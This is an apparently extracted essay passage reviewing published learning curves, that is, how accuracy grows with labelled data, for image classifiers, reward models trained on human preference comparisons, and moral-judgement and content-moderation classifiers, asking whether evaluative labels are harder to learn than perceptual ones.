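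Current models need far fewer examples than earlier ones. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of linear probes trained on such models, averaged over 11 datasets including ImageNet, pets, cars, food, textures and satellite images. One model, DINOv3, learned from images without captions. Another, PE-Core-L, learned from images paired with text, so it can also use the name of each class.

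| Labelled images per class | DINOv3, images only | PE-Core-L, images and class names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 83.8% |
| 1 | 62.0% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 89.4% |
| 8 | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| 16 | 86.2% | 91.4% |

On ImageNet, PE-Core-L reaches 82.7% accuracy with one labelled photograph per class and 84.7% with 16. A common test of label efficiency uses 1% of ImageNet's labels, which is 12 or 13 images per class according to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026). With that many images, the 2017 networks, which were trained from scratch, still scored close to chance.

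Much of the one-image result comes from the class name. Bensaid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the photographs of a class scatter around a central point and the name gives a second, imperfect estimate of where that point is. The best estimate of the centre is then

(n × average of the n images + κ × name) / (n + κ),

where κ is the number of images that the name is worth. It is large when photographs of a class vary widely and the name lands close to their centre. In their tests, the best value was between 4 and 8 for models that had learned to match images with text. A result with "no labels" therefore still depends on a developer supplying a good name, and on a model that has seen how people use it.

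*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) reports that DINOv3 distinguishes dogs from cats with 80.2% accuracy given one labelled photograph of each, and 97.8% given 16. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, reaches 99.6% from the words alone. Herzog and Wang attribute the weak one-photograph results to ambiguity. Two photographs with different labels also differ in background, lighting and pose, so a single pair doesn't show which difference the labels refer to. A few more examples are enough to resolve this, because the model already represents the difference between a dog and a cat.

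Pretraining also makes exponents harder to interpret. In the table, DINOv3's error falls from 38.0% to 13.8% as the data grow sixteenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.37 if the floor is zero. PE-Core-L's exponent is only 0.15, although its error is lower at every dataset size. Its curve is shallow because the model could do most of the task before it was trained on any labelled images. A reward model built on a good pretrained model might have a shallow curve for the same reason, so the number of labels it needs to reach a given error is a better measure of difficulty than its exponent.

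Better models have also reached error rates below the floors estimated from earlier learning curves. Hoiem and colleagues' fits for a small ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an error floor of 5.7% when the model was trained from scratch and 12.5% when it was pretrained. A linear probe on the largest model in *DINOv3* (2025), trained with the full set of labels, misclassifies 4.0% of the images.

### Flowers, aircraft and cells

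Accuracy varies widely between perceptual tasks even when the model and the number of labels are the same. Two of the 11 datasets that Bensaid and colleagues used require fine distinctions among about a hundred classes, one of flower species and the other of aircraft models. With one labelled image per class, PE-Core-L classifies 96.5% of the flowers and 70.3% of the aircraft correctly. With four, it reaches 99.5% and 75.1%, so its error rate is about fifty times as high for aircraft.

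The number of classes does not predict the difficulty well either. With one label per class, accuracy is 86.4% on satellite images of ten types of land use, ten points lower than on the hundred-odd types of flower. Coarse distinctions can also be harder than fine ones. With full labels, DINOv3 identifies bird species 92.4% of the time but types of scene only 81.1%. Scenes were also hard for the older networks. Hoiem and colleagues' small ResNet, trained from scratch on 400 images per class, misclassified 58% of the images in Places365, which has 365 types of scene, compared with 28% for CIFAR-100.

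*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) makes a wider comparison, testing linear probes on 18 tasks. Probes on one frozen vision transformer are 90% accurate for flowers, 50% for aircraft, 24% for objects in infographics and 2% for a set of microscope images of cells. Some tasks with objective answers are also hard. In *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025), a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 20 labelled images per class counted the objects in simple artificial scenes correctly only 56% of the time.

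In one underwater dataset, how common a class was seemed to matter less once the model was pretrained. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports essentially no correlation between how many training images a category had and how well a linear classifier on DINOv3 embeddings recognised it. With eight labelled images per category, the classifier recognised octopuses about as well as a network trained on the whole dataset. With only 20 categories, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect, and it does not cover kinds of animal that never appear in training.

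Any gap between recognising and judging should be compared with this spread. With all the labels in the aircraft dataset, dozens per class, DINOv3 reaches 88.2%, well below PE-Core-L's result on flowers with one label per class. An evaluative concept could therefore need dozens of times as many labels as an easy perceptual one and still fall within the range of perceptual tasks. To show that values are unusually hard to learn, an experimenter would need to find a larger gap or compare them with perceptual questions of similar difficulty.

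### Why the benchmarks flatter perception

In most of these experiments, the test images come from the same source as the training images. Bensaid and colleagues also tested their 16-image ImageNet classifier, unchanged, on other collections. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.2% on a newer set of photographs meant to resemble the original test set, and to 71.0% on sketches. Separating the training and test data can also change which method looks better. *Does It Depend on the Split?* (2026) compares frozen DINOv3 features with a fine-tuned ResNet at mapping tree species, and DINOv3 does better relative to the ResNet when the test patches come from different places than the training patches.

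Some pretrained models may also have trained on images unusually relevant to the benchmarks. The training data for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, included web images chosen to resemble the training images of several standard benchmarks, including the flowers and the aircraft, but excluded near-copies of the test images. DINOv3's data was collected with a similar method, but Bensaid and colleagues found no list of the starting datasets and no record that near-copies were removed. A developer with an unusual set of images might not get the same benefit.

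The labels were also easier to learn from than ordinary human judgements. ImageNet's makers showed candidate photographs to several people and kept those that enough of them agreed on. This removed many ambiguous pictures, though the label audits found that many errors remained. Developers who collect comparisons of chatbot answers often keep the pairs that are hard to judge. This difference in filtering will account for some of the difference between the learning curves for photographs and for chatbot answers.

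## Measured learning curves for reward models

Researchers who train reward models usually report how many percentage points of accuracy each doubling of the data adds, and rarely fit exponents. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, so random guessing would get 50%.

### The first curves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI measured one of the earliest curves in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. They then trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, so an eightfold increase added only a little more than three points. Each doubling of the model's size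 added about 1.8 points.

The reward models may have had little room to improve. Trained on all the data, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was approaching the accuracy of a single human rater, and OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues tested the same model on summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, it agreed with the raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

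Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, measured a steeper curve for a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with quoted sources. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points, while doubling the reward model's size added only 0.4. They argue that the quotations made the raters' judgements less noisy, because it is easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. The smaller dataset may also have contributed to the steeper curve, as gains tend to be largest early on.

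At 1.8 points per doubling, gaining ten more points of accuracy would take about 5.6 doublings, or about 47 times the data. The final WebGPT reward models used about 16,000 comparisons, so they would need about 750,000. At the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured, the same gain would take about 550 times the data, or 35 million comparisons instead of 64,000. Both estimates extend a straight line far beyond the measurements, and the gains must eventually slow because no model can predict individual raters' choices perfectly.

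Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic looked for cheaper data that could replace some of the paid comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they first trained models to predict preferences in public data, such as votes on forum answers and reversals of vandalism on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 or 5,000 pairs from each of several tests, which covered summaries, ethics and the likely continuation of a passage. With either number of pairs, large models that had gone through the first stage were more accurate on average than those that had skipped it.

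*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported learning curves for about 140,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmfulness. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of dataset size, though OpenAI's summary comparisons produced a less regular pattern. Accuracy was lower on pairs where both answers scored highly. As chatbots improve, their answers therefore become harder to rank, and a developer may have to keep collecting labels to maintain the same accuracy.

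Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied much smaller datasets. To avoid paying for human labels, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. The label always favored the answer this model scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many new comparisons did, so the models were limited by data rather than training time.

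There was no disagreement between raters, so it can't explain this threshold. Larger models did not get past the threshold much sooner than smaller ones, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up. Their reward models had at most three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### The same doubling buys different amounts

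In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained the same models on four public datasets. Doubling the training data helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it added 2.4 to 4.7 points depending on the model. Larger models gained less from each doubling, perhaps because they had learned more beforehand. Shen and colleagues also mention that the reward model for Meta's Llama 2 was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

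These gains were measured on test comparisons from the same source as the training data. On RewardBench, the public set of answer pairs, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one case, training on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The gain from doubling the data therefore depends on how well the training data match the test, as well as on what the raters were judging.

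A shallow curve can also make a reward model seem robust to bad labels. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, the models kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy. According to the formula for random flips, this much noise is equivalent to losing 84% of the data, or about 2.6 doublings. At 1.8 points per doubling, that would cost 4.8 points. If the best accuracy was around 75%, the actual loss was between 3.5 and 5 points, about what the formula predicts. The models tolerated the bad labels largely because the extra good ones were not worth much. (The results were less comfortable for HH-RLHF, on which one model lost a fifth of its accuracy.)

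*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds similarly slow returns when a chatbot optimises for a learned reward. When optimisation is strong enough that data is the limiting factor, performance grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 then improves performance by only about 12%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, so returns can be slow even without human raters whose values conflict.

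### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used far more data. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once, and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources throughout training.

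The tests were adversarial, objective or subjective. In adversarial tests, the worse answer reads well but contains a planted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Objective tests have checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming. Subjective tests use the preferences of Chatbot Arena users (who compare chatbots on a website), HelpSteer2's trained raters or GPT-4.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
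|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 tests) | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Objective (6 tests) | No improvement on any test | Weak fall on two tests, rise on two harder ones | Loss falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 tests) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

On the subjective tests, the loss soon levelled off or even began to rise. All 15 million training labels were evaluative, recording which answer forum readers liked better, and only the tests differed. The experiment shows that a large model can keep learning about correctness from millions of such votes, while the same votes soon stop improving its predictions of what chatbot users like. It is therefore not strong evidence that preferences are harder to learn than facts.

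After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the largest model suddenly dropped. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted this.

### Why the subjective curves were flat

Wang and colleagues suspect that style, particularly length, is responsible. The longer answer had won in most of the forum pairs. Early in training, the model chose correctly in 82% of the held-out pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had, as would be expected if it relied heavily on length. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same while accuracy on the second kept rising, so the model was gradually learning to rely less on length.

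That would lower the model's scores on tests whose raters like long answers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two benchmarks. On each, the reward model picked the best of 256 answers to every question, and an AI judge assessed its choice. The judge for Arena Hard is told to look for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, and scores there kept improving until training reached about 10 million pairs. The judge for Alpaca Eval is told only to look for the best answer from a human perspective, and the largest model did best there after only 0.6 million pairs.

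Style can't fully explain these results. Wang and colleagues corrected for it by predicting the raters' choices from the length and formatting of the answers as well as the reward model's scores. After the correction, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective tests, but more training data still did not help. They call this an open question. The correction made almost no difference for HelpSteer2, whose curve was also flat.

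Noise in the tests doesn't fully explain the flat curves either. If raters make random slips and agree with one another 63% of the time, a real improvement of ten points would show up as about five, which is still visible. Overconfidence can raise a model's loss without changing its accuracy, because confident mistakes add more to the loss. But the correction for style also rescaled the scores, which should remove most of that effect, and the curves remained flat.

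*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an eight-billion-parameter reward model predicts human preferences with 77% accuracy in the same family of Chatbot Arena tests. A seven-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs reached 63%. Models of about this size can evidently learn much more about human preferences than Wang and colleagues' model learned from forum votes. However, Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources, some of which may contain votes very like those in the test.

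A mismatch between forum readers and the test raters seems the most likely main cause. Wang and colleagues also trained a model only on StackExchange's mathematics site, and it predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as the model trained on the whole network. Whatever carries over from forum votes to chatbot users must therefore be fairly general. Preferences specific to chatbot users may hardly appear in forum votes, in which case another ten million votes would not help. Close votes were not the problem, since training pairs separated by only one or two votes gave about the same results as pairs separated by 11 or more.

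### From 7,000 comparisons to 800,000

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on comparisons of chatbot answers, which are closer to what the subjective tests measure. They used about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from RLHFlow. The table gives the style-corrected accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model with and without the earlier training on forum votes. The human test consists of Chatbot Arena votes, and the mathematics test requires the model to pick the correct one of two solutions.

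| Fine-tuning comparisons | Human preference, no forum votes | Human preference, with forum votes | Mathematics, no forum votes | Mathematics, with forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

Without the forum votes, increasing the data from 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons added 3.4 points on human preference and 9.4 on mathematics. That is nearly seven doublings, so each doubling added on average about 0.5 points on human preference and 1.4 on mathematics. The seven-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points on human preference and 7.9 on mathematics.

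The three datasets differ in their questions, answers and label sources as well as in size, so these rows don't form a single learning curve. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, come from a language model. If the largest dataset contained more mathematics, accuracy on mathematics would rise faster even if preferences were just as easy to learn. A proper test would use random subsets of a single dataset.

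The two tests also leave different amounts of room for improvement, because a perfect model could get every mathematics pair right but could not fully predict individual users' votes. If 80% were the best possible accuracy on the votes, the additional data would have closed 22% of the remaining gap, compared with 31% for mathematics. Mathematics would still show the larger improvement, but by a much smaller margin than in raw percentage points.

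Training on forum votes helps a model learn human preferences, although the flat loss curves did not show this. On both tests, a model trained on the votes and then fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons beat a model fine-tuned on 100,000 comparisons without the votes. The benefit was smaller for human preference than for mathematics, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew, to 0.8 points with 800,000.

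### Better labels or more labels

An ordinary comparison records which answer won but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons into groups and ranks those in each group by how strong the preference seems to be. Training then pushes the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the preference is stronger. When a group has only one comparison, the method is the same as standard Bradley-Terry training.

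In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers, and how far they agreed was used to measure the strength of the preference. Reward models trained using this measure scored three points higher on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, than models with standard training. They also matched the standard models' final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

But those savings are in pairs, and each pair needed four judgements. Labelling 700 pairs therefore takes 2,800 judgements, compared with 1,000 for labelling 1,000 pairs once each. The method saves judgements only if a developer already planned to collect several per pair. The cheaper signals that Kaufmann and colleagues tried worked much less well. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could have been chance, and using their response times did not help. Raters also had to answer other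 questions about each pair, which may have obscured any link between response speed and preference strength.

Improving the labels can matter much more than adding more of them. Liu and colleagues started with a carefully chosen set of about 80,000 comparisons and added pairs from public datasets. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better model than the original set alone, but performance kept rising when they curated the additional pairs. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the full collection, outperformed the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

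In the curation, people first check a small set of comparisons under detailed rules. Language models then label many more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples, and reward models help filter the rest. In one round, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points. Filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, and showing them the human-checked examples added another 0.9.

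How people did the checking made a large difference too:

| What the raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new curation | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same raters worked under all three conditions, so their values presumably did not change. With better information, they produced labels worth eight times as much by this measure. Without better information, a gain of 3.2 points would take two to three doublings of the data, at 1.1 to 1.8 points per doubling. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

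The benchmarks include mathematics, programming and factual accuracy, where many answers can be checked with a search engine or by running code, so the results don't show that careful labelling makes taste easy to learn. The work involved was also greater than the figure of 290,000 pairs suggests, because Liu and colleagues needed human checks and other trained models to choose them.

Written criteria can reduce the number of comparisons further. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge model that receives a list of criteria suited to each question before it chooses between two answers. Its performance improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. A second model, which writes the criteria, scored 85.6 after 1,000 examples and 86.0 after 12,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models were still close to chance with so few labels, so their threshold of 2,000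 comparisons can't be a general minimum for learning preferences. The threshold depends on what the model has already learned and what it receives besides the labels.

### Beside the image curves

Reward models do not look unusual in how many points they gain per doubling of training examples. The last two rows of this table come from the linear probes that Bensaid and colleagues tested on 11 image datasets.

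| Task | Range of labels | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 |
| Comparing answers with sources, Nakano and colleagues | Up to about 16,000 | 1.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues | Varies | 2.4 to 4.7 |
| Human preference, Wang and colleagues (different datasets) | 7,000 to 800,000 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, Wang and colleagues (different datasets) | 7,000 to 800,000 | 1.4 |
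| Images, PE-Core-L | 1 to 16 per class | 1.1 |
| Images, DINOv3 | 1 to 16 per class | 6.1 |

A small gain from each doubling of examples can mean that a model has nearly mastered its task or that it has learned most of what it can from the labels. PE-Core-L gained as little per doubling as the reward models that judged summaries. But it had little left to learn, while the reward models were approaching the accuracy of a human rater, which was much lower than PE-Core-L's.

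Percentage points of accuracy also are not directly comparable between reward models and image classifiers. A reward model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a ten-point gain covers a fifth of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy. For an image classifier with a thousand classes, the same gain covers about a tenth. A developer can also raise a reward model's measured accuracy by testing it on easier pairs, in which one answer is much better than the other.

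Exponents would be a better basis for comparison if anyone knew the floors, meaning the lowest possible error rates. Suppose a reward model is wrong about 30% of pairs, and doubling its data removes 1.1 points of error. If raters agree 73% of the time, the floor is between 16% and 27%, depending on how their disagreements are spread. The exponent is 0.12 if the floor is 16% and 0.66 if it is 27%. Image classifiers trained from scratch had exponents from 0.12 to 0.69, so evaluative labels could be as slow to learn from as the slowest image task or nearly as fast as the fastest.

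Pretraining also complicates these counts, because they leave out labels from earlier stages. The models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons had already trained on 15 million forum votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that uses no preference labels in its first stage. The model learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, then trains on a smaller set of human rankings. With seven billion parameters, it scored an average of 5.8 points higher than the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model on tests of preference, though the comparison was not quite equal because it also receives a reference answer to compare each new answer with. Still, a change in earlier training can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs to learn the same preferences.

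## Learning curves for moral judgement and harmful content

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their learning curves are hard to compare with those of image classifiers. Systems that judge one item at a time are more similar to image classifiers. A moderation system decides whether a comment or an advert breaks a rule, much as an image classifier decides whether a photograph shows a dog. Some researchers have trained models to judge everyday acts in the same way.

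### Driverless cars and whom to save

In the online game Moral Machine, players decide whether a driverless car should stay on course and hit somebody or swerve and hit somebody else. People in more than 200 countries made about 40 million of these decisions. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took the 12.5 million decisions in which the car was empty and tried to predict which group of pedestrians each player would save.

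The "choice model" gives a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a man, a girl or a dog, and adds up the values on each side. It adjusts a side's total if the car would have to swerve to save that side, or if the people on it are crossing illegally. It then turns the two totals into a probability with the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. These labels are therefore comparisons too, though each dilemma is presented as a single item, fully described by 42 variables. The neural network receives the same 42 variables and no moral principles.

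| Model | Numbers to learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every character counts the same | 1 | 57.1% |
| One value for people, one for animals | 2 | 63.0% |
| A value for each character | 20 | 73.2% |
| Also swerving and illegal crossing | 22 | 76.3% |
| Also six types of dilemma | 28 | 77.1% |
| Neural network | About 3,500 | 77.4% |

The network's lead depends on the amount of data. With about as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment would collect, the choice models did well and the network lagged behind. The network kept improving with more data and overtook the choice models only when it levelled off, somewhere above 100,000 decisions.

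To find out what the network had learned, Agrawal and colleagues looked at dilemmas on which it beat the 22-number model. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat legally, and the car must swerve to save the woman. Players saved her 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%. The 22-number model predicted only 41%, because it added up her penalties without accounting for the choice being between a human and an animal. The game's designers had built dilemmas around six contrasts, including humans against animals and old against young, but had not told the players.

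Adding these six types to the choice model nearly closed the gap. Adding them to the network helped when data were scarce but not when they were plentiful, which suggests that the network had used many of its 100,000 labels to learn six features that a person could write down in a line. Both models were learning the same judgement, so the number of labels needed depended heavily on which features the model was given at the start.

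The plateau at 77% is weak evidence that moral judgement is hard to learn, because disagreement among players limits how accurate any predictor can be. In the ten dilemmas the paper describes in detail, the more popular side won 73% of the votes on average, so even a predictor that always picked that side would have matched only 73% of individual decisions. Those ten are cases where the choice model did badly, and votes on other dilemmas may be more lopsided, but 77% could easily be close to the highest accuracy possible.

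The results also bear on shapelessness, since none of the 42 variables is evaluative and 28 weights on neutral facts predict the players' choices almost as well as the network does. But the game covers a tiny range of situations, and its designers chose the characters and contrasts because they expected them to matter. Even here the preferences had exceptions. For example, players strongly favoured humans over animals, except when all the humans were criminals.

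### Delphi and 1.7 million everyday judgements

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a short description of an act in ordinary English, rather than 42 variables, and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. The judgements came from five earlier datasets, including one of rules of thumb about everyday conduct and one based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

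Delphi judged 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection correctly, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Its verdicts also changed sensibly with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

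Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website could fairly easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and that its makers added a disclaimer within days. Delphi apparently judged that spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents was okay but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

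If the labels had left unusual cases undetermined, one would expect a model to have high average accuracy but make bad errors on those cases. This pattern is not unique to morality. Delphi received over four million queries, many from people trying to make it fail, and few image classifiers have been tested that way.

The figure of 1.7 million also does not show how many judgements Delphi needed. GPT-3's score is a poor guide to current general models, because language models have since outscored people on some ethics datasets without training like Delphi's. It is unclear, however, how much such scores show. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that they mostly test whether models match human judgements on carefully curated scenarios. Researchers have also reversed models' verdicts by rewording a scenario without changing anything morally relevant, which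 would rarely change a person's verdict.

### Tweets, comments and memes

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, measured learning curves without a pretrained model. They trained a simple linear classifier, using only short strings of letters as input, to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages (most of them African) and tweets by sentiment in 12. They scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the items in every class and wrongly assigns few others to it.

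With 400 labels, the topic classifiers reached on average 90% of the score they got from all the available data, and the sentiment classifiers reached 78%. According to fitted curves, reaching 95% took about 575 labels for topic and 2,300 for sentiment in the median language. This fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of the task being more evaluative, because the target is a share of the score on the full dataset, and the sentiment datasets were mostly larger, which raises the target. In Swahili, where the two datasets were nearly the same size (1,658 articles and 1,810 tweets), sentiment needed only about twice as many labels (1,680 against 848).

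Even that factor of two may have little to do with values. For topics, the classifier received a headline and up to 1,000 characters of each article, whereas for sentiment it received tweets, which are short and noisy and often mix languages. Like the film reviews whose labels Northcutt and colleagues checked, the tweets also test only whether a reader can tell what the writer felt. When trained on all the data, the Swahili classifier still scored only 0.43 on sentiment, compared with 0.80 on topics.

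Labelling hate speech requires raters to make their own judgement. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts and trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants. In a pilot, raters who answered one overall question barely agreed (kappa 0.18). Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement on the combined label rose (alpha 0.43 to 0.49), and raters agreed more about what a comment referred to than about whether it was hostile.

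The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained language models on labels from either people or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was asked the same two questions as the people and was given no labelled training set. The test labels always come from people. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, averaged over the four models. The 530 comments are a random sample.

| Training labels | From people | From GPT-5.2 |
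|---|---|---|
| 530 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| 3,800 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| 24,774 | – | 75.0 |

Between 530 and 3,800 labels, each doubling of the number of labels added 1.4 points with human labels and 1.2 points with GPT-5.2 labels. Beyond 3,800, the gain per doubling fell to 0.4 points. These learning curves are about as shallow as those of reward models, although the scores are different kinds of percentages.

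When GPT-5.2 answered the two separate questions instead of one overall question, classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels improved by 1.8 to 5.0 points. This was comparable to the 3.5 points gained by going from 530 to 3,800 labels. GPT-5.2 also had a consistent bias that training on more of its labels would only reinforce. It labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than the human raters did.

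Learning curves for hateful memes are less consistent. *Beyond Hate* (2026) reports curves for two models that process images and text together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved sharply over the first 12% of the data (at most about 1,200 memes), then mostly levelled off. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy hardly changed with more labels, either because the model could already do the task or because it could not learn it.

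### Unsafe adverts from a few hundred labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes Google's classifiers for adverts that break policy, for example by being clickbait. Fewer than 1% of real adverts are clickbait, so a random sample contains very few.

The method starts with a language model given a written description of clickbait and at most a few examples. The model labels a large pool of adverts, often inaccurately. A program then groups similar adverts into clusters, separately for those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program picks out pairs of adverts that are nearly alike but have opposite labels, and human experts label these pairs. The developers set aside some of the expert labels for testing and fine-tune the model on the rest. The improved model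 then labels the pool again, and the cycle repeats until the model's labels agree with the experts' as well as the experts' agree with one another, or until the model stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, because even policy experts disagree about what counts as a violation. They tested two small versions of Google's Gemini model on two tasks, and compared the expert labels with about 100,000 crowdsourced ones.

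| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The larger model did much better with 250 to 450 expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did about as well with either set. The experiments therefore used 220 to 400 times fewer expert labels than crowd labels. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no detailed results.

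A figure of a few hundred examples understates the work, because pairs of experts rated the adverts and the test sets needed another 150 to 250 adverts. The simpler task therefore took roughly 1,300 expert judgements. About 40% of the chosen adverts were violations, compared with 5% in the crowdsourced data. Counting only violations, the number of examples fell from about 5,000 to between 100 and 160, a factor of 30 to 50.

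It may never have been necessary to collect all 100,000 crowd labels. The post gives no learning curve for them, and if the crowd-trained model had already levelled off at 5,000 labels, most of the "reduction" would come from removing labels that did not improve the model.

None of the models came close to the experts. After a few hundred well-chosen labels, the larger model was about as good as a crowdworker. If violations make up 40% of the test adverts and the model flags about that many, a kappa of 0.56 means it agrees with an expert on 79% of adverts, while two experts agree with each other on 91%.

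### Better labels or better-chosen adverts

Krause and Chang changed the labellers and the adverts at the same time. They report no run in which experts labelled random adverts or crowdworkers labelled borderline ones, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The crowdworkers' mistakes can't fully explain the low score of the model trained on their labels, because a model that copied them perfectly would have scored 0.59 on the simpler task and this one scored 0.36. The crowd-trained model's training adverts were mostly easy, but the test adverts were all borderline, so it trained on few adverts like those in the test. The expert-trained model's training adverts were chosen in the same way as the test adverts. The gap between the two models might well be smaller on ordinary adverts.

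In theory, developers need fewer labels if they choose borderline cases, an approach known as active learning. Suppose that adverts could be lined up from the most honest to the most misleading, with a single cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable. A developer who labels random adverts needs about 300 to place the cut-off within 1% of the adverts with 95% confidence. Labelling the advert in the middle of the range still in doubt each time takes only seven, because each label halves that range. Disagreement reduces this advantage, because experts disagree most near the cut-off and one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half.

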